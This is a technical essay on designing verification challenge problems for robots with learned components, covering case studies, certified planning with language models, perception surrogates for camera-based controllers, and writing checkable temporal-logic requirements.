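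The learned component should do something that no simple rule could do, and many existing examples fail this test. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compared two versions of each of eight industrial systems, including adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and rocket landing. One version had a conventional controller and the other had a network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The learned versions had on average 25.7 per cent more core blocks in their design diagrams and 20.5 per cent more connections. If entrants can't prove such a network safe, an engineer can use the conventional controller instead. Recognising a pipe in a noisy sonar image passes this test, because engineers have no short formula for what a pipe looks like.

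### Four candidates

Four of the cases in the workshop report show how these criteria work in practice. The underwater vehicle comes from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. ARIAC is an industrial robot competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| Case | Mission | Learned parts | What researchers checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
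| Underwater vehicle | Follow a pipe or cable and avoid obstacles | Networks that label sonar images | The networks, parts of the closed loop and the mission logic | Uncertain surroundings that the vehicle can only partly observe |
| Debris grasping | Grip a dead spacecraft's engine nozzle and pull it closer | None | Five requirements by proof and eight by monitoring, out of 20 | Moving targets, and whether the proofs carry over to the real software |
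| ARIAC | Collect parts into kits, with people nearby | None required | One distance rule, monitored in simulation | How the controllers decide, and how they would behave on real robots |
| Mine drone | Inspect new tunnels and fly home alone if the radio link fails | None in the first version | A model of the return function, tested in simulation | Drift, new obstacles and the effects of dust |

The underwater vehicle, a BlueROV, fits the criteria best. Its mission has several phases, and it is the only one of the four in which neural networks are central. The networks label the parts of each sonar image, and the vehicle uses those labels to steer. Farrell and colleagues report that researchers verified the networks and aspects of the closed loop. The researchers also computed reachable sets during the mission, a method called online reachability, to account for uncertain surroundings.

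The phases of the mission are managed by a behaviour tree, a branching diagram in which a signal regularly passes from the root towards the leaves, where the actions are. A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a selector node tries them in order until one succeeds. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska and Johnson (2022) translated such trees into the input language of a model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a model. They applied the translation to the controller of an underwater robot in a DARPA project.

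They also found at least three definitions of a parallel node, which runs all its branches regardless of their results. Suppose two of its three branches succeed and one fails. Under one definition the node fails because a branch failed, while under another it succeeds if the threshold is set at two successes. The same diagram could therefore make a vehicle continue its mission or abandon it, so a designer has to publish the rules along with the tree. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report that the tool now also accepts trees with neural components and generates Python code from them, so entrants can run the same tree they analysed.

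A designer could start from *SUAVE* (2023), which provides a simulator and a vehicle model for a pipeline mission. The vehicle searches for the pipeline, follows it and can recover its thrusters if they fail. The designer could replace the software that detects the pipeline with a trained sonar network.

Sea trials are harder to share. In *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025), a learned controller steered a BlueROV2 around virtual obstacles in a harbour in Marseille. Real obstacles might have damaged the vehicle. The trial therefore tested how the controller avoids obstacles while the vehicle moves through real water, but not whether the vehicle can sense them.

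### What hardware and simulation reveal

The debris case has no learned component, but it shows why a designer should test the requirements on real hardware. The software takes a depth image of a rocket nozzle, divides it into smooth patches, works out a possible grip for each patch and picks one. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) wrote 20 requirements for the system. They proved that a model of the software meets five of them, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. They used runtime monitors to check eight, including one of those five, against logs from a simulator and from a testbed with two industrial arms.

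All the monitored requirements held in simulation, but two failed on the testbed. The gripper had to apply its maximum force of 180 newtons, which it did not always reach. The arm had to pull the target at least 0.3 metres, but its safety mode stopped it earlier. The team changed the force requirement to a range of 100 to 180 newtons and the minimum pull to 0.2 metres. They chose the force range by experiment, and when they cut the force to 40 newtons, the target slipped out and the monitors reported it. However, their table of requirements still contains the original values, so a designer who copied it would include the two requirements that failed on the testbed. Their discussion also gives the distances in centimetres instead of metres.

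The Dafny proofs also cover less than they appear to, because Dafny had no equivalent of the image-processing libraries and Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues wrote simplified versions. One returns the unfiltered image whenever filtering would remove every point. This guarantees that the result is never empty, but only applies to the real software if its library does the same. In both the simulator and the testbed, the target started at rest, so the results do not show that the system could catch a tumbling one.

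ARIAC has the opposite strengths. Anyone can run the simulation, and entrants can use any controller they like. In 2020 the score depended on choosing the right parts, placing them accurately and working quickly. Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, pointed out that a robot could hit a simulated person and still get the highest score. They added a monitor for the minimum distance in an international standard on robots that work near people:

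*d* = *k*ₕ(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *k*ᵣ*t*₁ + *B* + *δ*

Here *k*ₕ and *k*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*₁ is the time the system takes to detect the person and signal a stop, *t*₂ is the time the robot takes to stop, *B* is its braking distance, and *δ* is an extra margin. The team set *t*₁ to 1 second, *t*₂ to 1.5 seconds, *B* to 0 metres and *δ* to 2.6 metres. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second must then stay 7.6 metres apart. A braking distance of zero is odd for a robot that takes 1.5 seconds to stop, so a designer who reuses the rule should check that value.

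The monitor does not depend on how a controller works, so entrants can keep their code private. But this also means there is no fixed system to prove anything about. A designer could turn ARIAC into a challenge problem by publishing one trained controller along with the warehouse and the distance rule.

The mine drone has the most demanding mission. A pilot flies it into newly blasted tunnels that people can't safely enter, and if the radio link fails, it has to return by itself. It can't simply land, because a damaged battery could ignite methane or coal dust. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes the operating conditions in unusual detail, including the size of the main corridor, the spacing of reflective markers on its ceiling and a maximum flight time of about 15 minutes.

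Their first version records the pilot's commands and carries them out in reverse. This needs no learning, but small errors build up. If the drone's heading is wrong by two degrees, it will be 1.7 metres off course after 50 metres. Rocks may also have fallen since the outward flight. The team therefore wants the drone to find its position from the markers and steer around new objects, and a learned component would be easier to justify for that job. The link can fail at any moment, so a proof about the return flight has to cover every state that the outward flight can reach.

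Ryan and colleagues modelled the return function as a state machine, a diagram of modes and the events that switch between them. The notation would support formal proofs, which they mention only as a possibility. In simulation, the drone at first failed to reverse its commands because of a mistake in the model's logic. Extensive tests in a working mine are impractical, and the team's test space does not reproduce the heat and dust. The University of York has since built a systematic test method, SCALOFT, on the mine simulator ALOFT, which makes the case easier for other groups to attempt. Those groups would still have little evidence that the simulated drone behaves like a real one exposed to dust.

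### What robots run in 2026

Many research robots now run models far larger than those in the neural-controller competition. Some use vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Others use a general-purpose language model to select the movements or write the control program.

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. The vision-language-action policy π0.5 succeeded in 7 per cent of attempts, and the best such policy in the comparison succeeded in 35 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, choosing each gripper position directly, reached 22 per cent. A system that used a library of control programs written in advance by coding agents reached 70 per cent.

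Some robots combine the two kinds of model. In *RoboVerify* (Liu, Kwok and colleagues, 2026), a policy acts until it fails, then a language model takes over. In tests on a real robot, a cheap language model succeeded in 20.8 per cent of attempts when it proposed one action at a time, and in 75 per cent when it proposed five actions at each decision and chose between them using measured distances. The name *RoboVerify* refers to this choice, in which the model evaluates its own suggestions without any proof. The improvement is so large because errors compound. If each decision is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, a task with *n* decisions succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. For 20 decisions, this is 36 per cent when *q* is 0.95 and 82 per cent when *q* is 0.99.

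Limited access to a model, as well as its size, makes it difficult to use in a challenge problem. GPT-6 Astra is proprietary, so entrants can't download its weights and analyse them. The same problem arises in *CORAL* (2026), where a BlueROV2 underwater robot surveys oyster shells in a pool while a vision-language model, accessed through a cloud service, plans where it should go. If the provider changes the model, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

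### Where to put the proof

A designer can ask entrants to verify the network itself, a simpler safety layer around it, or each plan before the robot carries it out.

Verifying the network is the only one of these options that directly tests what the network has learned. Entrants need its weights, and it has to be small enough for their tools to analyze. For a controller, the designer can state the requirement in terms of the physical system it controls, such as "never hit the wall". Requirements for perception are harder to state, because nobody can write down the set of all sonar images that contain a pipe. A common substitute is to prove that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's output. This does not prove that the original output was correct or that the vehicle will encounter similar images at sea.

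A safety layer is a simpler program that overrides any of the network's proposals that would lead to danger. Entrants verify only that program, so the network can be any size. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, including two that suit this purpose. One is to prove in advance that the system never leaves a safe set of states. The other is to check each proposed movement and reject it if the reachable set touches an obstacle. Both depend on correct estimates of the robot's state and surroundings, so if a learned perception system misplaces an obstacle, the safety layer will steer around the wrong place.

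A safety layer may also keep the robot safe by preventing it from doing its job, so the designer needs a separate requirement that the robot make progress. The layer also needs a safe action to fall back on. A warehouse robot can often stop, but the mine drone can't hover for long and shouldn't land in the tunnel.

*LEAP* is an example of checking each plan. Its language model writes a short program in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, to describe all the movements that would do the job. The program consists of conditions of the form *g*(*q*, *θ*) ≥ 0, where *q* is a planned movement and *θ* is one possible version of the scene. Some conditions express the goal, and others the laws of physics or the limits of the robot. A numerical solver, not the language model, then looks for a movement that satisfies them.

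The system does not know the scene exactly, so it uses an interval for each uncertain quantity. A plan passes if

*g*ᵢ(*q*′, *θ*) ≥ 0 for every condition *i*, every *θ* in *Θ* and every *q*′ in *B*(*q*).

*Θ* contains every scene that the intervals allow, and *B*(*q*) contains every movement that the robot might make when told to perform *q*. For example, a two-fingered grip can carry a cup only if 2*μN* − *mg* ≥ 0, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction, *N* is the force of the grip and *mg* is the cup's weight. If *μ* is 0.5, *N* is 15 newtons and the mass is between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms, the left side is at least 11 newtons for every mass in the interval, so the condition holds. The checker calculates such bounds exactly, and Lean can then produce a formal proof that the conditions hold. As with reachable sets, a plan that fails the check might still have worked.

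In one demonstration, the robot had to lift a cup and keep it level. Water in the cup doubled its expected mass, and the conditions then allowed only a grip around the side, not by the rim or handle. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm directly, put the gripper into the water. An operator set some of the movements by hand, so the demonstration illustrates the idea but is not a fully verified run. In three other tasks on a real robot, *LEAP* completed 13 of 15 attempts and GPT-6 Astra completed five.

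Fan and colleagues also had both systems predict whether 30 recorded movements would succeed. *LEAP* was right about all 30 and GPT-6 Astra about two. Half of the movements succeeded, so giving the same answer every time would have scored 15. GPT-6 Astra did so much worse than this that the comparison is weak evidence for *LEAP*, although getting all 30 right is impressive by itself.

The certificate covers only the conditions in the program. If the language model omits a glass beside the cup, a certified plan may knock the glass over. Fan and colleagues list other gaps. The real scene may lie outside the intervals, the robot may not follow its commands closely enough, a condition may fail between the checked points, or the contact between gripper and object may not follow the chosen laws.

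On RoboDojo, *LEAP* carried out only plans with a Lean proof and succeeded in 73.8 per cent of attempts. The failures include attempts in which it found no acceptable plan, so this figure does not show how often certified plans failed. Anyone who sets a problem of this kind should ask entrants to report failures to find a plan separately from failures of certified plans.

The designer could also write the conditions and intervals in advance and ask entrants to accept or reject a list of plans. This would remove the risk that entrants' language models describe different tasks, and the answers would be easy to compare. But the problem would be much narrower than the competition's, where one proof covers every permitted starting state, because a robot with a certified plan for one scene may have none for the next.

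### Whether a small network is still worth posing

The argument against using small networks is that verifying them may teach us little about the robots people are now building. A proof about a controller with a few hundred neurons does not carry over to a policy that takes camera images and written instructions as input. Many of the small controllers do jobs that conventional ones can do, and they are often easier to analyse than the plant they control. A designer could reasonably verify safety layers or plans instead, since this already works with the largest models.

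However, those methods leave learned perception unproved, and entrants currently have a good chance of proving something about the learning itself only if the network is small. Large models have not replaced smaller ones everywhere. The open BlueROV2 platform runs a neural image detector on a computer with eight gigabytes of memory inside the vehicle, while a conventional optimiser steers. An underwater robot with a poor connection can't depend on a model in a data centre. The detector is much larger than the competition's networks, but closer to them in size than a frontier language model is.

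A small network therefore seems worth including in the challenge problem when real robots use a network of modest size for the same job and a simple rule could not do it. A reduced sonar network for the underwater vehicle would qualify, but another cruise controller would not. Farrell and colleagues want clearer statements of which questions a case study can answer. A proof for the sonar problem could show that the vehicle stays near the pipe under the stated sonar model and currents, but it would not cover a language model that decides which pipe to inspect.

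## Modelling the sensors and the surroundings

Perception is the hardest part of a robot to put into a challenge problem. A proof about a closed loop has to cover every measurement the controller could receive in each state, so it needs a mathematical model of how states produce measurements. A speed sensor's reading might be modelled as the true speed plus or minus two per cent, but nobody has an exact model of how states determine a camera's images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, consider the requirement that a network recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. To state this exactly, a designer would have to define what every car looks like from that distance, in all weathers and against every background.

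The number of inputs makes verification even harder. Suppose four numbers describe a robot's state and its camera produces a grey image of 128 by 128 pixels. The controller receives 16,384 numbers instead of four. A tool that splits the range of each state variable in two has 16 pieces to analyse, but splitting the range of each pixel in two would give 2^16384 pieces, a number with almost 5,000 digits. Nearly all of these pieces contain only images that look like random noise, because the real images depend only on the four state variables and a few conditions such as the light. Separate ranges for each pixel can't represent this dependence. If a white line can appear in any one of ten columns, a tool that treats the pixels as unrelated also has to allow for ten lines or none.

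Some researchers avoid the problem by considering only small changes to known images. *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild* (Luo, Ma and Han, 2023) proposes such benchmarks for networks that detect objects or label the parts of a driving scene, but they examine only the network. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) points out that adding noise to an image also misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks. To prove something about a vehicle's path, a designer has to replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a stand-in that a tool can analyse.

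Much of this research uses the same example, an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centre line and its heading error, the angle between its nose and that line. A neural network, TaxiNet, estimates both from an image, and a simple rule turns the estimates into steering. The name TaxiNet refers to more than one network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies Boeing's version, which takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Katz and her co-authors used a much smaller one that takes grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers.

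### Generating the runway images

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a network that produces images. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. A GAN pairs a generator, which produces images, with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for training images. Its inputs are the aircraft's two state variables and two extra numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same state, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view.

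The generator's output has the same form as TaxiNet's input, so the team joined the two into one network with four inputs. Tools can bound the output of this network as they would for a small controller. The aircraft steers by the rule

*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

where *φ* is the steering angle in degrees, *p* is the estimated distance from the centre line in metres and *θ* is the estimated heading error in degrees. Katz and her co-authors divided the states into a 128 by 128 grid and computed the smallest and largest steering angle in each cell, over all latent values. The equations of motion then gave the cells that the aircraft could reach next. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. For some starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, the analysis could not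 rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway.

This guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, the team calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. The check exposed a rival generator that left out large parts of the centre-line dashes. But it used only the training images, so it doesn't show how closely the generator can match new ones. Also, two images that differ by only a few pixels may still lead to different steering. The team also cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced odd images near the limits. This barely changed the results of the check, but nobody can say which runway conditions the excluded values represent, so it is unclear what the cut removed from the guarantee.

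Cai and colleagues showed that the grid had made the results looser than necessary. Bounding the steering separately from the state loses the link between them, as in the corridor example, and rounding up to whole cells after each step adds more error. They attached the equations of motion to the joined networks and analysed several steps at once. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final reachable set was 175 per cent larger than theirs. They also introduced the camera-based braking problem that CLIPPER could only partly settle.

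CLIPPER's developers have since determined whether the remaining cells are safe. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combined several methods, including backward analysis, which starts from a crash and works out which earlier states could lead to it. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours on high-end graphics processors.

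As with CLIPPER's earlier results, braking distances alone determine the outcome in many of these cells. The car slows by 2.53 metres per second squared even without a braking command, and by 7.93 under full braking. It starts up to 60 metres from the obstacle at up to 30 metres per second. So whatever the network does, about 32 per cent of the starting states lead to a crash and about 38 per cent are safe. The camera affects the outcome only in the remaining 30 per cent or so. A designer who reuses the problem should report the results for those states separately.

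### Geometry and world models

A runway is simple enough that geometry could replace the generator. In the standard pinhole model of a camera, a point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *fX*/*Z* pixels to the side of the image's centre, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Suppose *f* is 100, the camera points straight down the runway, and the runway's edge is 10 metres from the centre line. The left edge 50 metres ahead appears 20 pixels left of the image's centre if the camera is on the centre line, and 30 pixels left if the camera is 5 metres to the right of it.

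NNLander-VeriF, a 2022 framework by Santa Cruz and Shoukry for verifying landings by camera, uses this kind of geometry. Every term has a physical meaning, so an engineer can check the model by measuring the runway and the camera. But the model does not include skid marks, puddles or parked vehicles. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, note that geometric methods work well for landing or lane keeping but struggle in less structured places.

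Geng et al. instead use a world model, a network that learns to reproduce what a sensor would observe in an environment. Their model produces exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state and has no latent variables. They object to latent variables because the range of these variables has no physical meaning, so a cautious designer has to choose a wide range, and the tool then has to cover images that the camera would never produce.

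One method trains the world model to be accurate where the controller is sensitive. It covers one patch of each training image at a time, measures how much the controller's action changes, and gives more weight to the patches that change it most. It also penalises any difference between the controller's actions on a generated image and on the original. On a braking car and three standard control exercises, the verification tool's bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

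Part of this improvement comes from solving an easier problem, because with one image per state, the proof doesn't cover variation in lighting or weather. The penalty also ties the surrogate to one controller, so a designer who lets entrants retrain the controller would need a new surrogate.

The experiments give good evidence that accuracy in pixels is the wrong thing to measure. In one exercise, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Adding the penalty made the images slightly less accurate but the runs much more realistic. Their average deviation from runs that used the simulator's own images fell from 3.05 to 0.07 per cent of the range of states.

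Akinwande and colleagues kept some variation in the images but gave it a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking problem, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The car's state determines the shapes in the image, while the sun's height mainly changes brightness and colour. A proof therefore covers every sun height in that range, and an engineer can compare the range with conditions on a real road. The team proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 had not yet been analysed.

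They also built world models for the taxiing problem. One with 50,000 parameters reproduced test images more accurately than the 232,000-parameter generator from 2021, even though that generator had been trained on those images. The comparison on the colour braking problem is less fair, because the world model received the true height of the sun for each frame, while the GAN used the midpoint of its latent range.

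Two features of the braking problem limit how well the proofs apply to a real car. First, the model lets the sun's height change at every step, 20 times a second. A safety proof under this assumption also covers a steady sun, but a crash found in the model might depend on the sun jumping across the sky. Second, the team replaced the original network for estimating distance, which uses attention, with a convolutional one that is easier to analyse. In a separate test, their tool proved 120 cells safe in ten hours with the convolutional network, but only 10 cells with an attention network of the original size. The attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate, so an engineer would prefer to install it even though it is harder to verify.

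### Leaving the images out

Boeing's larger TaxiNet needs a different approach. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the camera and network together as a random draw, which avoids modelling images. To estimate the probabilities, they ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each answer. The aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead in 7,035 of them, and the network classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. In the model, an aircraft that is pointing straight therefore appears straight with probability 0.675, left with probability 0.304 and right with probability 0.021.

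The team added simple models of the aircraft and its controller, and a probabilistic model checker calculated how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn too far. This calculation does not depend on the size of the network, and for 30 steps it took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The team also added a runtime check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and on those the network's accuracy for heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent.

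The model draws the error at each step independently, which is its weakest assumption. Under this assumption, the chance that a straight aircraft appears to point left five times in a row is 0.304⁵, or about 0.3 per cent. But if a shadow on the taxiway causes the mistake, the shadow will still be there in the next image, and the true chance could be close to 30 per cent. Repeated errors matter because, under the steering rule from the 2021 work, a constant heading error of 5 degrees leaves the aircraft about 3 metres to one side, whereas errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out.

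Rare errors are another difficulty. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left was mistaken for one pointing right, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. The standard 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its rate is still about one in 700 images. Păsăreanu and her co-authors calculated confidence intervals for the overall risk, but they left out mistakes they had not observed, and the calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

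They also assumed that the mix of images stays the same over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The table shows the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, when the lighting can change after 20. Each starting condition holds with a probability of at least 90 per cent. In the last row, the lighting changes at random at every step, in the same proportions as in the data.

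| Lighting | Start centred and straight | Start near the centre | Start far to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Mixed at every step | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

For a centred start, the mixed data give a risk of about 31 per cent. This is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one, so a designer who publishes only average error rates would mislead entrants about both conditions.

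Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk without knowing the order of the lighting conditions. Suppose that every 20-step stretch, bright or dark, fails with probability at most *ε* when it begins from a permitted distribution of states, and that the runs which survive end in a permitted distribution too. Then *k* stretches in any order fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

If *ε* is 0.05, the bound for ten stretches is 40 per cent. Calculating the bound doesn't require predicting the weather, but it becomes too loose to be useful on long journeys.

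A working group at a 2024 seminar proposed keeping the images but compressing them, according to Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*. The group would train an encoder to turn each image into a few numbers that separate what matters to the controller, such as the position of the runway, from what does not, such as the light. A second model would learn how the numbers change from step to step, and existing tools would verify that model.

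The group would measure the encoder's reliability by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any kind of network. For example, an engineer could rank the encoder's errors on 99 test images from smallest to largest. If the next image comes from the same source, its error will be no larger than the 95th with a probability of at least 95 per cent. But a run of 200 images would contain about ten larger errors on average. The engineer would have to rank runs instead of images to get a guarantee about a whole run. The guarantee also fails if conditions change.

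The seminar report gives no results for this proposal. Geng and colleagues leave to future work the related step of finding a statistical bound on how far the real system can differ from its surrogate.

### Other vehicles, weather and unknown objects

A proof has to cover whatever might be in front of the camera, so it needs a model of the surroundings as well as of the camera. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions that proofs about vehicles usually rely on and that break down in real autonomous systems. These are that the system knows where the relevant objects are, to within some error, that the designer knows how every other road user might act, and that the equations of motion correctly predict the effects of those actions.

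Their example of a car approaching a stop sign can show what happens when the first assumption fails. The car may accelerate only if

2*bD* ≥ *v*² + (*A* + *b*)(*Aε*² + 2*εv*)

where *D* is the distance to the sign, *v* is the car's speed, *b* is its braking, *A* is its maximum acceleration and *ε* is the longest time between decisions. With *v* at 10 metres per second, *b* and *A* at 5 and 2 metres per second squared and *ε* at 0.1 seconds, the sign has to be at least 11.4 metres away. Suppose it is actually 10 metres away, so that the car can just stop if it brakes immediately, but the vision system puts it at 12 metres. The car accelerates for a tenth of a second, and even full braking then leaves it 1.4 metres past the sign. The rule was correct, but the distance was not.

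Fulton and colleagues recommend that a system keep checking its assumptions as it runs. Their software found objects in a video game by comparing parts of the image with stored pictures, and they acknowledge that they could not ensure the matching was reliable.

The most cautious way to model other road users is to set worst-case bounds on their behaviour. The safe distance of 103 metres in the straight-road problem allowed for a front car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the designer assumes that no car brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, the distance falls to about 47 metres. The wider bound gives a stronger guarantee, but on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into a gap of 103 metres. The designer should therefore publish the reason for each bound along with its value.

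Probability distributions suit conditions that people have measured many times, such as rain or the height of the sun. They are less suitable for other drivers, who respond to what the vehicle does. A distribution of how drivers behave around human-driven cars may not apply around an autonomous vehicle that brakes earlier than a human would. Dangerous combinations of conditions are also rare, so their estimated probabilities depend on very little data.

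The designer also needs a way to describe the scenes, such as a scenario program, which contains a short list of objects and rules for placing them. Scenic is a language for writing these programs. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) uses it in a toolkit that searches for failures in simulation. One of the paper's programs is based on a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turning left hit a self-driving car after two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. On each run, the program randomly places one stopped car within half a metre of the middle of its lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it.

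In another of their tests, a car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search could vary the positions and directions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. The search showed that the neural network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

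Few designers would think to list an orange vehicle as a hazard, which is a good argument for automatic search. But the search could find the problem only because Dreossi and colleagues had allowed the colour to vary. A search cannot find problems caused by objects that the program leaves out, such as fallen ladders.

A scenario program could also provide the bounds and distributions. Entrants who want a proof would cover every value in each range, and those who want a probability would use the distribution over that range. The designer could then accept proofs, probabilities and examples of failure for the same set of scenes. This is possible only for features that the surrogate takes as inputs. The colour braking model has an input for the height of the sun but none for the colour of another vehicle, so nobody could use it to prove that the car is safe behind an orange vehicle.

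### Publishing a sensor model that others can use

Groups working on problems with the same name may be verifying different systems. Geng and his co-authors studied a car braking for an obstacle in the driving simulator CARLA, as did CLIPPER's developers. One car receives 96-by-96-pixel images and makes ten decisions a second, while the other receives 32-by-32-pixel images and makes 20. The two groups' results can't be compared, and neither can results for the two versions of TaxiNet.

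To avoid this, a designer should publish the surrogate itself, including its weights and image size, along with every step that prepares an image for the controller and how often the controller acts. The designer also has to state the range of each latent variable and whether its value stays fixed during a run, because these details change what an entrant has to prove. In the taxiing problem, an entrant who used latent values up to 1 would have to prove more than an entrant who stopped at 0.8.

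The designer should also measure the surrogate's error against real data. All of the image-generating networks described above learned from simulated images, so their sim-to-real gap is unknown. A designer with a real robot could record images in known states, keep them out of the training data, and compare the controller's commands on those images with its commands on images generated for the same states. The designer should report both the average and the largest differences, separately for conditions such as bright and dark. Publishing the images would let others repeat the test. Akinwande and colleagues could not tell whether their test images were new to the older braking surrogates, because nobody had released the training data.

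Finally, the designer has to state where the sensor model holds. For the taxiing generator, the model holds on one 200-metre stretch of runway, up to 11 metres from the centre line and for heading errors up to 30 degrees. The starting states should lie well inside these limits, because the aircraft moves and the tool's over-approximation grows. If a computed set extends beyond 11 metres, the tool relies on images for which the generator had no training data. Entrants should then have to answer "unknown", even if their tool reports a proof.

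## Writing requirements that a tool can check

Once a designer has described the robot, its sensors and its surroundings, entrants still need to know what to prove. People usually express demands on a robot in ordinary language, such as "do not hit anyone". A tool needs a formula that is either true or false of each possible run. For a robot that works among people, the designer could write

*p*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ 0.5 for every person *i* and every time *t* from 0 to 60

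where *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the distance in metres between the robot and person *i* after *t* seconds. The formula settles questions that the sentence left open, and not always as the designer intended. It does not cover the 61st second, and the robot breaks it if someone walks up to it while it is parked. If that should not count as a failure, the formula has to apply only while the robot is moving.

Published formulas can have similar problems. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) studies a car following another along a lane. It defines a state as unsafe if |*d*| ≥ *L*/2 or *f* ≤ *W*, where *d* is the car's distance from the middle of the lane, *L* is the lane's width, *f* is the distance to the car ahead and *W* is the length of a car. If *d* is measured from the middle of the car, a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane can have almost half its body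 over the line and still count as safe. Keeping the whole car inside the lane would require |*d*| ≤ 0.85. The paper repeats the formula for its experiments without the absolute value bars around *d*. If *d* is negative on one side of the lane, the car could then leave the lane on that side without violating the requirement.

### Always and eventually

A safety requirement is that the system never enters an unsafe state, and a reach requirement is that it gets to a goal. A reach-avoid requirement combines the two. Akinwande and colleagues use a version for camera-based systems in which every run must enter the goal set at some step and avoid unsafe states at every step, for any lighting or weather within the stated range. Their unsafe states can change from step to step, so they can represent another vehicle on a known path.

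A reach requirement needs a deadline. Without one, no simulation can refute it, because a robot that has not arrived after an hour might still arrive later. The goal should also be fairly large. The simplest way for a tool to prove a reach requirement is to show that, at some moment, the whole computed set of possible states lies inside the goal. If some runs leave a small goal before others enter it, this proof fails even though every run reaches the goal.

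Temporal logic is a notation for such statements about time. Its two most useful operators are *G*, "always", and *F*, "eventually", each with a time interval. For the corridor robot, let *w* be the distance to the nearest wall and *g* the distance to a door at the far end, both in metres. A reach-avoid requirement could then be

*G*[0, 60] (*w* ≥ 0.3) and *F*[0, 60] (*g* ≤ 0.5)

In words, the robot stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for a minute and comes within half a metre of the door at some point in that minute.

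The order of the operators matters when one is nested inside the other. *F*[0, 50] *G*[0, 10] (*g* ≤ 0.5) means that the robot reaches the door within 50 seconds and then stays there for ten. *G*[0, 50] *F*[0, 10] (*g* ≤ 0.5) means that at every moment of the first 50 seconds, the robot will be at the door at some point in the next ten. A robot could satisfy the second formula by repeatedly leaving and coming back, but it would have to first arrive within ten seconds.

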